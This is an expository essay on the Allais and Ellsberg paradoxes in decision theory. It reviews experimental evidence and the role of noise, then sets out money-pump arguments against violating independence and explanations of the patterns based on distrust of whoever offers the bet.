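Blavatskyy and colleagues reanalysed 83 experiments from 30 studies, with 9,152 pairs of answers (the published version has 81 experiments from 29 studies). They included only pairs of Allais's common-consequence type and concluded that the paradox is a fragile finding. The table gives some of the results they collected. "Reverse" means choosing the riskier gamble in the first question and the safer one in the second. Top prizes are in 2010 dollars.

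| Experiment | People | Top prize | Consistent | Allais pattern | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huck and Müller, hypothetical | 401 | $5.7 million | 51% | 34% | 16% |
| Huck and Müller, hypothetical | 501 | $28 | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| Huck and Müller, real money | 524 | $28 | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| Conlisk, odds in one list | 236 | $8.8 million | 50% | 44% | 7% |
| Conlisk, odds in stages | 212 | $8.8 million | 72% | 11% | 17% |
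| Blavatskyy, real money | 70 | $34 | 51% | 4% | 44% |
| Baillon and colleagues, real money | 155 | $23 | 41% | 3% | 56% |

Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested participants from the Dutch population as well as a group of students. The size of the prizes had a large effect on how often people broke the theory, but paying out small prizes for real made very little difference. The students were even more consistent. With small prizes, only 4 of 79 broke the theory when the money was hypothetical, and 6 of 74 did when it was real.

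John Conlisk kept the prizes in the millions and changed only how he presented the odds. When he split the gambles into stages, which makes it easier to see what the options have in common, the share of people showing the Allais pattern fell from 44% to 11%. This fits the idea that many people would respect independence if they noticed that it applied.

Across all the experiments, Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that showing the odds as a single list adds about 13 percentage points to the share of people with the Allais pattern. Moving the middle prize closer to the top one, by a tenth of the top prize, adds about 2 points. Multiplying the prizes by ten adds roughly 4 points if they are hypothetical and 11 if they are real. (The paper describes these last effects as being per 1% increase in the prize, but the variable is the logarithm of the prize, so I have converted them.)

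One explanation for the reversals is that the chances of winning in Allais's second question, 10% and 11%, look nearly the same, so people go by the size of the prize. In his first question, choosing 3B over 3A gives up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In Pavlo Blavatskyy's experiment, the riskier gamble swapped a 50% chance of the middle prize for a 25% chance of the top prize and a 25% chance of nothing. His second question therefore offered a 50% chance of the middle prize or a 25% chance of the top one, and those probabilities are easy to tell apart.

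Even when the Allais pattern doesn't appear, people can still violate expected utility theory. In the experiment by Aurélien Baillon and colleagues, 59% of people gave answers that no utility function over the prizes fits, and nearly all of them erred in the direction Allais did not predict.

The same three economists published a separate review of common-ratio pairs, like Yudkowsky's, in 2023. It covers 143 experiments from 39 studies, and 78% of them show the usual effect, according to Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. But researchers have mostly tested similar gambles. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, used both reviews to compare the share of people who took the safer gamble in the first question with the share who did in the second.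 In the 48 common-ratio experiments that copied Kahneman and Tversky's odds, the first share was 30 percentage points higher on average, compared with 19 points in the other 95. For common-consequence pairs, the gap was 17 points in experiments with Allais's odds and minus 3 points in the others.

### How noise can imitate inconsistency

Random error in people's choices can produce a gap between two percentages even when their preferences are consistent, so a gap alone does not show that preferences are inconsistent.

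An agent whose utilities for $0, $24,000 and $27,000 are 0, 0.99 and 1 prefers the A option in both of Yudkowsky's questions. The difference in expected utility is 0.0194 in the first question and 0.0066 in the second, where the chances of winning are smaller. If each comparison has a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, the agent picks 1A about 83% of the time and 2A about 63% of the time. If the two errors are independent, it shows the Allais pattern (1A and 2B) in 31% of trials and the reverse in 10%. The choices of a thousand such agents would look like a clear case of the Allais paradox, even though they all have the same utility function.

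This kind of error can pull the second percentage down towards 50%, but not below it. Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore propose a stricter test, which counts an experiment as showing the effect only if most people choose the safer gamble in the first pair and most choose the riskier one in the second. By that test, 41% of the 143 common-ratio experiments show the effect and 7% show its reverse.

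Noise can even switch the majority's choice between the two questions if people's tastes differ. *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two thirds of people prefer the safer gamble in both questions and one third prefer the riskier. In the first question, everyone chooses the gamble they prefer. In the second, those who prefer the safer gamble find the options so close that they choose at random. Two thirds of people therefore choose the safer gamble in the first question and one third in the second.

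Noise can explain only a limited gap between the two questions. Someone who prefers the safer gamble, and picks it at least half the time in each question, can be at most 50 percentage points more likely to pick it in the first question than in the second. The same limit applies to someone who prefers the riskier gamble, and so to any mixture of the two kinds of people. Noise could therefore just about explain the 45-point gap in Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio pair, but not the 65-point gap in their other pair. Gaps of more than 50 points are rare. They occur in only five of the 83 experiments in the figures that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected, and one of those five is in the reverse direction.

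Echenique and Tserenjigmid object that a test this lenient would almost never detect a real violation of expected utility. They simulated 10,000 experiments on agents who follow prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, and whose real preferences switch between the two questions. Noise could explain the results of all but 3 experiments, whereas the majority test detected the switch in 9,727.

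They also question whether errors work as the example assumes. If the agent's utility for $24,000 instead drifts from moment to moment, sometimes above 33/34 of the utility of $27,000 and sometimes below, the agent picks 1A exactly as often as 2A, because both questions have that same threshold. Any gap is then evidence against expected utility. Which account is right is partly an empirical question, and McGranaghan and colleagues did find in a 2026 paper that noise affects the second choice of a common-ratio pair more than the first.

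### Asking for amounts instead of choices

Another way to deal with noise is to ask people to name a sum of money. With Yudkowsky's gambles, we could ask what sum for certain would be as good as a 33/34 chance of $27,000, and then what sum, received with a 34% chance, would be as good as a 33% chance of $27,000. An expected-utility maximiser would name the same sum both times, the one whose utility is 33/34 of the utility of $27,000. Random errors will scatter people's answers, but if the errors average to zero, the mean answers should still agree.

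The published version of the study, *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), used this method with 900 people online and found no systematic Allais-type preference. The same people also made ordinary paired choices, where noise could produce the common ratio effect even among people whose valuations showed no such preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that valuations can mislead too. If the errors are in utility and the utility curve flattens, an upward error adds more dollars than an equal downward error takes away, so the averages can differ even for someone who obeys the theory. This is a weakness of comparing averages, but it may not explain the null result. The 2022 appendix works out the usual case, in which the curve flattens and the utility errors are equally large in both questions. The bias then makes an Allais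 effect appear where none exists, so the errors would need some other structure to hide a real effect.

In a much broader study published in 2026, McGranaghan and colleagues recruited 2,102 people online in October 2022 and tested 20 combinations of odds. They asked how large the top prize would have to be to make the riskier gamble as good as the safer one. Both the common-ratio and the common-consequence effects appeared near the classic odds. The common-ratio effect disappeared when the second question cut the chances of winning by half or less. The common-consequence effect reversed when the riskier gamble offered poor odds of the top prize, which agrees with the reversals in the earlier review. Ordinary choices by the same people led to the same conclusions.

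In Yudkowsky's pair, a 33/34 chance of winning in the first question falls to about one in three in the second. These odds are close to those at which the effect does appear, but his prizes are about a thousand times larger than the ones in this experiment.

In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich choose between gambles in 18 pairs, 11 times per pair, with real money at stake, while a computer timed their answers. People tend to be slower and less consistent when two options are nearly equal in value, so response times give information about their preferences. For each pair, the researchers counted how often a person had chosen each option within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If the person chose one option at least as often as the other at every time limit, and more often at some,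 then every model that fits the data, within a very broad class, implies that the person prefers that option.

This test gave a result in 89% of cases. Among students with a result on both questions of a common-ratio pair, 9% to 14% preferred the riskier gamble when the alternative was certain, and 52% to 65% preferred it when the chances were scaled down. Two of the three common-consequence pairs showed a weaker effect, and the third showed none. The guarantee strictly applies to a person's true frequencies and response times, which 11 repetitions can only estimate, but differences this large would be hard to attribute to noise.

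### Whether people stand by their answers

People can have a stable preference that they would rather not have. In a famous example, Savage admitted in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that he had been drawn to 3A and 4B. He then laid out the gambles as 100 numbered tickets, much like the table of balls, and found that he now preferred 4A, which he believed corrected an error.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck tested this reaction more widely in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first asked people, with money at stake, which of several axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and then had them choose between lotteries. People whose choices broke an axiom they had endorsed got a chance to reconsider. Many revised their choices to fit the axiom, which suggests that they saw the original choices as mistakes. But an experimenter who points out a conflict may also be hinting that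 it needs fixing.

Todd Cherry and Jason Shogren asked students Allais's questions before and after exposing them to arbitrage, in which a trader profits from someone's inconsistent choices. According to a review by Blavatskyy and colleagues, consistent answers rose from 26% to 48% among 54 students who experienced real arbitrage, and from 33% to 54% among 61 students who encountered it only as "cheap talk". A group without arbitrage gave consistent answers 32% of the time over both rounds, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. But 43% of the real-arbitrage group and 38% of the cheap-talk group still showed the Allais pattern afterwards. Some of them may not have seen the connection, while others may have seen it and kept their answers, like the people Allais had in mind.

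### What the answers show about one person

Group percentages can understate inconsistency as well as exaggerate it. In a small experiment by Colin Camerer with modest hypothetical prizes, 6 of 20 people showed the Allais pattern and another 6 showed the reverse. The safer gamble was equally popular in both questions, as expected utility theory predicts, even though most participants had violated the theory. Group figures also obscured individual differences in the larger 2026 experiment. McGranaghan and colleagues sorted people's valuations into 27 possible patterns, and the most common one accounted for only 15% of observations. They estimate that about half of the variation in valuations reflects real differences between people and the rest is noise.

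A single pair of answers from one person is weak evidence too. The Zurich students chose the same option all 11 times in only 42% of cases, so asking them once would often have recorded a choice they didn't make every time. One student's choices and response times showed a preference for the sure prize in the first question of a common-ratio pair and for the riskier gamble in the second. If the test is right, no utility function over those sums of money fits that student's preferences. Another student also preferred the sure prize in the first question, and chose the riskier gamble in the second 6 times out of 11. Counting choices would put both students in the same category, but the second student's response times didn't show which option that student preferred in the second question.

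Consistent answers prove even less. Echenique and Tserenjigmid calculated the choices of one agent that follows prospect theory, and so violates independence, for 3,645 combinations of prizes and odds. The agent showed the Allais pattern in only 383 of them, about 10%. In the rest, one option was good enough that the agent chose it both times. In all 383 cases that showed the pattern, the sure prize was within 20% of the average payoff of the gamble it was paired with. It therefore makes sense to test a person by finding the sure sum that makes them almost indifferent in the first question, and building the second question from that sum.

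## How inconsistent choices can be made to cost money

An agent that answers 1A and 2B to a questionnaire has lost nothing. Yudkowsky's complaint about the pattern is that a trader could charge the agent for each preference in turn. Decision theorists call such a scheme a money pump: a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it paying for what it could have kept for free. The pump in *The Allais Paradox* is a switch with two settings, A and B, and it works like this:

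1. The switch starts at A. Before noon, the agent may pay a penny to move it to B.
2. At noon the trader rolls a hundred-sided die. On any number above 34 the game ends and the agent wins nothing.
3. If the game continues, the agent may pay another penny to move the switch back to A.
4. At 12:05 the trader looks at the switch. On A, the agent gets $24,000. On B, the trader rolls a 34-sided die and pays $27,000 unless it shows 34.

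The noon roll is the preliminary round that turns the first pair of gambles into the second, so before noon setting A amounts to 2A and setting B to 2B. The agent prefers 2B and pays the penny to switch to B. If the die then shows 12, the choice is between 1A and 1B, so the agent prefers A and pays another penny to switch back. The agent loses one cent for certain and a second cent with probability 0.34.

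The trader could charge much more than a penny. For the version of Bob who values every dollar equally but weights a chance p by p/(5 − 4p), 2B is worth about $179 more than 2A, and 1A is worth about $553 more than 1B. If Bob considers each offer on its own, the trader can take nearly $179 from him for certain, and a total of nearly $732 with probability 0.34.

### Two cents for a free lottery ticket

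Someone who never touches the switch wins $24,000 in exactly the same cases as someone who pays two cents to use it. The two cents are therefore a loss relative to an alternative that was available throughout. Many readers of the post nevertheless thought two cents a fine price for $24,000, and one worked out that they would finish the game $23,999.98 richer. If somebody else puts up the prize and the trader only operates the switch, the trader collects the pennies at no risk.

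Another commenter was happy to pay both times and compared the pennies to an insurance premium. But insurance changes what the holder receives when things go wrong, while the two payments together leave the prize unchanged. At most, they buy the pleasure of having the switch at the preferred setting at each moment. Yudkowsky's third post on the subject, *Allais Malaise*, allows that people who care more about feeling good about a decision than about money can do as they like. To make that position less comfortable, *Zut Allais!* (Yudkowsky, 2008) replaces the dollars with 24,000 lives and asks whether the reader would sacrifice one life to throw the switch and another to throw it back.

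### A pump that pumps once

With the switch, an agent who chooses 2B and then 1A loses money in a single game. The agent ends up at least a cent worse off however the dice land, so the argument doesn't use averages. Several commenters objected that the original questions offered each gamble once, while a money pump needs many rounds, and that over many rounds anyone would go by the averages. But someone who would sensibly choose B every time in a thousand games can still lose money by making these choices in a single game.

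The commenters are right that this money pump can't be repeated. Once the $24,000 is certain, the trader would have to make it uncertain again before collecting more, and the agent would refuse. Some other inconsistencies can be exploited repeatedly. Yudkowsky quotes an interview with a Las Vegas gambler who priced one bet at 550 points and another at 400, but preferred the cheaper bet when choosing between them. The experimenter could sell the gambler the first bet for 550 points, exchange it for the second, and buy that back for 401. This would leave the experimenter with a profit of 149 points and both bets, ready to repeat the trades. The gambler laughed and agreed that this was losing money, but doubted that the experimenter could show the pattern to be irrational.

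The philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that the sign of irrationality is being exploited, so any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough, however small. It also doesn't matter that few people will ever meet such a trader, because the argument concerns what an agent's preferences would lead it to do in a possible situation.

### Why pay the first penny?

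A more serious objection is that an agent with any foresight would keep its money. One commenter expected to want A after the roll, and so would leave the switch at A from the start and save a cent or two. Yudkowsky seems to take this objection seriously, and asks whether someone who knew the whole scheme in advance would still pay or would prefer to reconsider.

The answer depends on how the agent handles a sequence of choices. The agent that pays twice may be myopic, Gustafsson's term for an agent that treats each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make.

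A naive agent does a little better. It picks the available plan with the best prospects and takes the first step, without asking whether it will carry out the rest. The best plan here leaves the switch at B. If the trader sells the move to B only before noon, the naive agent buys it, changes its mind after the roll, and pays again. If the trader also sells that move after the roll, a cheaper plan, suggested by one commenter, is to wait and pay only if the game continues. The naive agent then waits, finds after the roll that it no longer wants B, and loses nothing. This is mostly luck, since it didn't foresee that it would change its mind.

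A sophisticated agent reasons backwards from the last choice, a method called backward induction. It predicts that it will want A after the roll, so paying the first penny would gain it nothing. It leaves the switch alone and gets 2A without paying, although it would have preferred 2B.

A resolute agent adopts a plan and follows it, even at points where it would have chosen differently without the plan. It pays a penny to move the switch to B and leaves it there after the roll, so it gets the gamble it wanted at the start.

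Foresight therefore keeps the sophisticated agent from losing money to the switch, but the agent still ends up with the gamble it likes less, which is odd because nobody stopped it from having the other. Its preferences are dynamically inconsistent: by 12:03 it would no longer want to carry out the plan it ranked highest before noon, even though the plan allowed for everything that had happened since. Violating independence is not the only source of dynamic inconsistency. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, and then, a month later, prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. A commenter noted that the preferences of people who discount the future in this way can satisfy independence at every moment.

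The economist Peter Hammond argued that this oddity is enough to show that the agent is irrational. He required a rational agent to end up with the same gamble whether it decides step by step or all at the start. Together with sophistication and some technical assumptions, this requirement implies expected utility theory. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) objects that this requirement and sophistication depend on different views of what the agent is trying to achieve. If its aim at each moment is to get the best gamble still open, then it should take the $24,000 at 12:03, and what looked best before noon no longer matters. If its aim is to do well by its ranking of the gambles that were open at the start, then it should leave the switch at B, and sophistication is a mistake. An agent that doesn't already satisfy independence has no obvious reason to accept both requirements.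 This is a good objection, so the defender of independence needs a case in which a sophisticated agent loses something.

### A pump for agents with foresight

Gustafsson provides one, which we can adapt to Yudkowsky's numbers. The switch now starts at B, and after the noon roll the agent may move it to A for free. Before noon, the trader offers to lock it at B for a penny. There are three ways the agent can play, and the table gives the result of each. (If the switch is at A, the second die has no effect, but we can imagine the trader rolling it anyway.)

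| | First die above 34 (66%) | Second die 1–33 (33%) | Second die 34 (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the lock | −$0.01 | $26,999.99 | −$0.01 |
| Refuse the lock, leave the switch at B | $0 | $27,000 | $0 |
| Refuse the lock, move the switch to A | $0 | $24,000 | $24,000 |

A sophisticated agent knows that without the lock it would move the switch to A, so refusing the lock means choosing 2A, while paying for it gives 2B less a penny. If the agent prefers 2B by more than a penny, it pays. But if it had refused the lock and left the switch alone, it would have been a penny better off however the dice landed. Myopic and naive agents never buy the lock, so this pump exploits only sophisticated agents, the ones that avoided the first pump.

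Backward induction is sometimes controversial, because it can require an agent to trust that it would still choose rationally after making an irrational choice. Gustafsson designed this pump to avoid the problem. If refusing the lock were not irrational, the agent could arrive at 12:03 without having made a mistake, and it would then move the switch to A. It could foresee this, so refusing the lock would mean choosing 2A over 2B less a penny, against its own preference, which is irrational. This contradicts the assumption, so paying for the lock is the only rational choice. Once the agent has paid, it has no further choices to make, so the argument doesn't depend on how it would behave after a mistake.

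The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, among others, replies that the agent has done nothing wrong, because before noon it could not make its later self leave the switch alone, so 2B without the fee was never really available. Gustafsson agrees that paying was sensible given the agent's preferences, but the argument is against those preferences. Only the agent's own preference for A after the roll prevented it from having 2B for free.

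So far the pump works only if the agent's preference reverses. Independence also forbids preferring 1A to 1B while being indifferent between 2A and 2B. To cover this case, we can reduce the $24,000 in both questions by so little that the agent still prefers the sure prize in the first. The reduced 2A is worse than the original, and therefore worse than 2B. The preference then reverses, so the trader can sell the lock. This step relies on transitivity and on the assumption that a chance of a better prize beats the same chance of a worse one. The full argument also uses completeness, to exclude agents that can't compare the gambles.

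Allais's own pair needs a different pump, because the lock exploits a preference between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and someone who prefers 3A to 3B and 4B to 4A may have no such preference. Gustafsson therefore gives the agent a ticket that a fair coin will turn into 4A on heads and 3B on tails. After the toss, the trader will offer to exchange 4A for 4B, or 3B for 3A, for a fee of two cents. The agent will accept in either case, so it faces an even chance of 4B or 3A, less two cents. Before the fee, that is a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, the same chances as the original ticket. The agent can foresee that the later trade will cost two cents without improving its chances. If the trader offers before the toss to go away for one cent, the agent will pay, although it could have kept the ticket for free by refusing every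 offer.

This second pump assumes that the agent dislikes having the same chances with less money in every case. Buchak, who defends the Allais pattern, accepts a stronger principle. Like the switch, the pump also assumes that only the overall chances in a two-stage lottery matter. A defender of the Allais pattern could reject that assumption and apply independence only to lotteries whose prizes are themselves lotteries. On that view, a coin toss between 4B and 3A is better than one between 4A and 3B, so the later trades improve the ticket.

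### Sticking to the plan

A resolute agent avoids both of these money pumps by planning to refuse the lock and leave the switch at B, and then following that plan. One of Yudkowsky's commenters described this policy without naming it. The commenter said they might choose 1A if the offer came unexpectedly, but if they knew in advance that it might come, they would settle on B and keep to it even when allowed to switch. They saw nothing inconsistent in this.

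It is hard to explain why the agent should leave the switch at B when, at 12:03, it would rather have A. Gustafsson finds six accounts of resolute choice in the literature and rejects all of them as answers to the money pump.

On the simplest account, the agent follows the plan against its own preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because a preference is supposed to take account of everything the agent cares about. The plan was a good idea before noon, when the alternative was a 34% chance of $24,000. At 12:03 the alternative is $24,000 for certain, so the original reason for the plan no longer applies.

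Perhaps the agent's preferences change when it adopts the plan, so that at 12:03 it prefers B. It then keeps its penny, but only by giving up the preferences the argument was meant to discredit. Or perhaps adopting the plan makes the agent unable to move the switch. This is a strange view of what plans do, and an agent that can prevent itself from moving the switch has an option the original problem didn't include. If we add that option, we can charge enough for it to make it unattractive.

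On a fourth account, the agent has a second-order preference for being steadfast. But if it cares about steadfastness, that concern is already one of its ordinary preferences, and we should include it in the outcomes. A fifth account does this by treating "winning nothing after keeping to the plan" and "winning nothing after abandoning it" as different outcomes. Gustafsson asks why anyone should care, at 12:03, about having made a plan at 11:59. Refusing a trade merely to avoid being pumped is no better, on this view, because an opportunity that has already gone is a sunk cost. On the last account, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. That may help when the agent is indifferent, but here it prefers A.

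The resolute agent's best defence starts by denying that rationality requires it to choose the gamble it prefers. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* argues that this depends on whether the agent values gambles as ends or only as means to outcomes. If only outcomes are ends, instrumental rationality leaves the agent largely free to decide which risks to take. An agent that wants only cookies could reasonably trade 40 of them for a 50% chance of 100, or decline. Likewise, at 12:03 the sure $24,000 and the 33/34 chance of $27,000 are both reasonable ways to pursue money. An agent that leaves the switch at B passes over the gamble it prefers, but it sacrifices none of its ends and avoids a certain loss. The philosopher Edward McClennen's resolute chooser can therefore keep its unusual preferences without giving up its penny.

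If preferences between gambles are themselves ends, the pump fails for another reason. Paying for the lock is then the best way to serve the agent's ends before noon, so it isn't irrational. But this view has a serious drawback, because we also couldn't call a person irrational for loving certainty so much that they would prefer a small sure sum to a gamble that pays more in every possible case.

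Mark Machina argues instead that an agent that violates independence still treats a risk as relevant after surviving it. The risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed". After the noon roll, the agent still regards the $24,000 as part of 2A and the larger prize as part of 2B, so it still prefers B and has no temptation to resist. In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children. She is indifferent between the children before tossing a coin, but once Abbie wins the toss, she wants Abbie to have the treat. Gustafsson replies that a fair award to Abbie is a different outcome from an unfair one, but he sees no good reason to care about a plan or a missed opportunity for its own sake.

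He acknowledges that this places a substantive limit on what people may rationally care about, which purely formal decision theory doesn't do. Allais's defenders can reasonably refuse to accept the limit, for much the same reason they could refuse Broome's limit on redescription. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, raises a related problem. A money pump works only if the same outcome appears at several places in a sequence of choices, which may be impossible if the agent cares about how it reached that outcome. Schwarz suggests considering an agent that cares only about money, as discussions of Newcomb's problem usually do. If a decision rule costs even this agent money, that is evidence against the rule for everyone. This removes most of Machina's defence, but not McClennen's. A resolute agent that cares only about money doesn't buy the lock, so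 the pump gives it no financial reason to change.

### What a money pump assumes

Even against agents that are not resolute, the argument works only under certain conditions:

- The terms are honest, and the agent believes them. Otherwise, as *Allais Malaise* points out, the problem is no longer the one described.
- The trader knows no more than the agent. A trader who had secretly seen the first die land on 80 could sell moves of the switch to perfectly consistent people. Gustafsson therefore requires the agent to know the whole series of offers in advance, and the trader to use no information that the agent lacks.
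- The agent's preferences stay fixed as the offers arrive. Someone might pay for B before noon, learn at 12:02 that they urgently need $20,000, and pay to return to A. They would lose two cents without having been inconsistent at any moment.

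## When the agent does not fully trust the party offering the bet

The case against choosing 1A and 2B has so far assumed that the agent believes the stated odds and expects to be paid. Most people, however, would be suspicious of a stranger who offered them $24,000 for nothing. In *Healthy scepticism as an expected-utility explanation*, the statistician Kadane (1992) points out that an expected-utility maximiser calculates with its own beliefs, which may differ from the odds the offerer states.

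Kadane concludes that neither Allais's gambles nor the urn problem that the American economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 is a paradox if the agent gives some positive probability to strategic behaviour by the offerer. Both seem to be cases in which it is reasonable to disobey expected-utility theory. Any such case threatens Kadane's position, because Kadane admires the theory and would use it for every choice under uncertainty. This defence changes only the probabilities, keeping the expected-utility rule and treating the outcomes as sums of money.

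### Trusting a promise more than a die

To apply the idea simply to Yudkowsky's gambles, suppose the agent thinks the offerer will honour a sure payment with probability s. If the prize depends on chance, the agent multiplies the stated chance of winning by h, to allow for loaded dice and excuses for not paying.

One reason h might be lower than s is that an agent promised $24,000 for certain knows it has been cheated if the offerer doesn't pay, and can complain. An agent that takes 1B and gets nothing may suspect the die, but it can't prove anything. Neither option in the second question offers this protection, because even an honest offerer would usually pay nothing on either.

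With u($0) = 0, the agent prefers 1A to 1B if

s × u($24,000) > h × 33/34 × u($27,000),

and it prefers 2B to 2A if

h × 0.33 × u($27,000) > h × 0.34 × u($24,000).

In the second line h cancels, so the threshold for the ratio of the two utilities stays at 33/34. In the first line the threshold falls to 33/34 × h/s. An agent whose ratio lies between the two thresholds chooses 1A and 2B, and both choices maximise expected utility. The amount of distrust this takes depends on how the agent values money:

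| Utility of money | u($24,000)/u($27,000) | Allais pattern if h/s is below |
|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | 0.889 | 0.916 |
| Square root of the amount | 0.943 | 0.971 |
| Flattens more sharply | 0.96 | 0.989 |

If the agent is sure that the offerer would honour a promise, distrust can explain the choices in the first row only if the agent sees at least an 8.4% chance that a winning gamble goes unpaid. In the last row, a chance of only about 1.1% is enough. Embarrassment could explain the last row's choices only if the agent disliked losing in 1B by more than a third of the value of the top prize.

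Kadane's "positive probability" is therefore right in the sense that some utility function fits the pattern whenever h is below s, however small the distrust. But a particular person's utility function may require quite a lot of distrust. In Allais's own pair, someone who values every dollar equally would choose 3A and 4B only if h/s were below 0.72. If $5 million is worth only twice as much to the agent as $1 million, any ratio below 0.917 is enough.

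The explanation also rules out some choices, which unlimited redescription of the outcomes does not. An agent that trusts promises at least as much as dice can never choose 1B and 2A. The explanation requires the agent to consider $24,000 safer as a promise than as a prize in a draw. Doubting that the offerer would part with a sum as large as $27,000 is not enough, because that doubt lowers the value of 1B and 2B in the same proportion and leaves the two thresholds equal. An agent that considers the promise safer would also keep its pennies in Yudkowsky's switch game, where setting A ends in a sure payment whether the agent chooses it before or after the noon roll.

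### When the prize is a clue to the odds

A suspicious agent might also use the prizes to judge the probabilities. If a die pays $27,000 on 33 of its sides and nothing on the other, the agent may wonder whether the die is fair. *SSB and Weighted Linear Utility As Expected Utility with Suspicion* (Bordley and Hazen, 1991) studies agents that treat the prize attached to a state of the world as information about how likely that state is.

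We can model this by giving each prize x a weight w(x), which is lower if the agent thinks the offerer would avoid paying it. The agent multiplies the stated probability of each result by the weight of its prize, and then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The expected utility of a gamble becomes

[p₁·w(x₁)·u(x₁) + … + pₙ·w(xₙ)·u(xₙ)] / [p₁·w(x₁) + … + pₙ·w(xₙ)].

Suppose that winning nothing has a weight of 1 and either of Yudkowsky's prizes has a weight of 0.7. Stated odds of 33 to 1 in the agent's favour then become 23.1 to 1. For an agent whose utilities are 0.96 for $24,000 and 1 for $27,000, the results are:

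| Gamble | Stated chance of winning | Chance after suspicion | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 100% | 100% | 0.960 |
| 1B | 97.1% | 95.9% | 0.959 |
| 2A | 34% | 26.5% | 0.254 |
| 2B | 33% | 25.6% | 0.256 |

The agent chooses 1A and 2B. Suspicion lowers its estimate of the chance of winning in every gamble except 1A, which has no losing outcome that could be made more likely.

Weighted linear utility, a rival to expected utility theory, uses the same formula, but its weights reflect the agent's tastes. Bordley and Hazen show that under reasonable circumstances a suspicious expected-utility maximiser can act as if it followed that theory. It can also act as if it followed skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, a theory that scores gambles in pairs and doesn't require preferences to be transitive. They conclude that suspicion explains at least as many apparent violations of expected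 utility as these theories do.

A tester may not be able to tell from choices alone whether an agent has unusual preferences or has ordinary ones but distrusts the party offering the bet. Distrust is easier to investigate than a preference for certainty, because the tester can ask the agent how likely it thinks a payout is.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg's problem concerns probabilities that nobody states. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw a ball at random, and the prize is always the same, say $100. Here is the first choice:

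- 7A: win if the ball is red.
- 7B: win if the ball is black.

And here is the second:

- 8A: win if the ball is red or yellow.
- 8B: win if the ball is black or yellow.

Many people choose 7A and 8B. With only one prize, an expected-utility maximiser takes the bet it thinks more likely to win, whatever the shape of its utility curve. Choosing 7A suggests that it thinks red is more likely than black. But adding the probability of yellow to both sides makes 8A more likely to win than 8B. The pattern violates Savage's sure-thing principle, because a yellow ball gives the same result for both options in each choice. Economists usually interpret it as ambiguity aversion, a dislike of betting on unknown odds.

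Suspicion gives another explanation of Ellsberg's pattern. Suppose the agent thinks there is a probability q that someone has filled the urn against whichever bet it takes, by leaving out the colour that would help, and otherwise thinks black and yellow equally likely. Then 7A wins with probability 1/3 and 7B with probability (1 − q)/3, while 8A wins with probability (2 − q)/3 and 8B with probability 2/3. Any q above zero makes the agent prefer 7A and 8B, which is Ellsberg's pattern. Unlike with Allais's gambles, q does not have to pass a threshold, because without suspicion this agent would be indifferent in both choices.

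But the agent has to suspect different things in the two choices. Avoiding 7B makes sense if black balls are scarce, and avoiding 8A makes sense if yellow balls are scarce, yet a single urn can't be short of both. Dominiak and Duersch (2015), in *Benevolent and Malevolent Ellsberg Games*, therefore treat both answers as one strategy in a game against whoever fills the urn. If there is a separate draw for each bet, the average number of prizes depends on the urn's contents as follows:

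| Bets taken | No black balls | Equal black and yellow | No yellow balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7A and 8A | 4/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 7B and 8B | 2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 7A and 8B (Ellsberg's pattern) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B and 8A (the reverse) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An opponent can hurt someone who chooses the same letter twice, because that amounts to betting on one of the unknown colours. Ellsberg's pattern (7A and 8B) and its reverse (7B and 8A) are both safe. Dominiak and Duersch distinguish between them using the opponent's attitude to risk. Against 7A and 8B, the contents of the urn make no difference. Against 7B and 8A, they affect how widely the winnings vary, so an opponent who likes or dislikes risk will fill the urn unevenly, and the agent would then do better to bet on the more common colour. In their analysis, when the opponent is not neutral about risk, Ellsberg's pattern is therefore the only pair of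 answers that belongs to a pure Nash equilibrium, in which neither player randomises or can gain by changing plans alone.

To fill the urn against the agent's bet, an opponent must know whether the agent will choose black or yellow. If the opponent sealed the urn before the agent chose, they had to predict the choice. So an agent that expects the urn to be short of whichever colour it picks is treating the offerer as a predictor. The agent's choice is then evidence about what is in the urn, which violates the condition that the probability of each state is the same whatever the agent does.

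According to Dominiak and Duersch, Ellsberg tried to keep the offers from conveying information by asking readers to imagine that the person offering the gambles had not determined the urn's contents and knew no more about them than the readers did. Dominiak and Duersch know of no experiment that fully meets these conditions.

### What an offer reveals

Ellsberg's precaution matters for ordinary bets too. Suppose someone offers an agent a bet that wins $110 if a fair coin lands heads and loses $100 if it lands tails. With probability k, the offerer already knows how the coin will land and makes the offer only when the agent would lose. Otherwise, the offerer doesn't know and always makes the offer. Given the offer, the chance of heads is (1 − k)/(2 − k). The agent gains money on average only if that chance is above 10/21, which requires k to be below 1/11.

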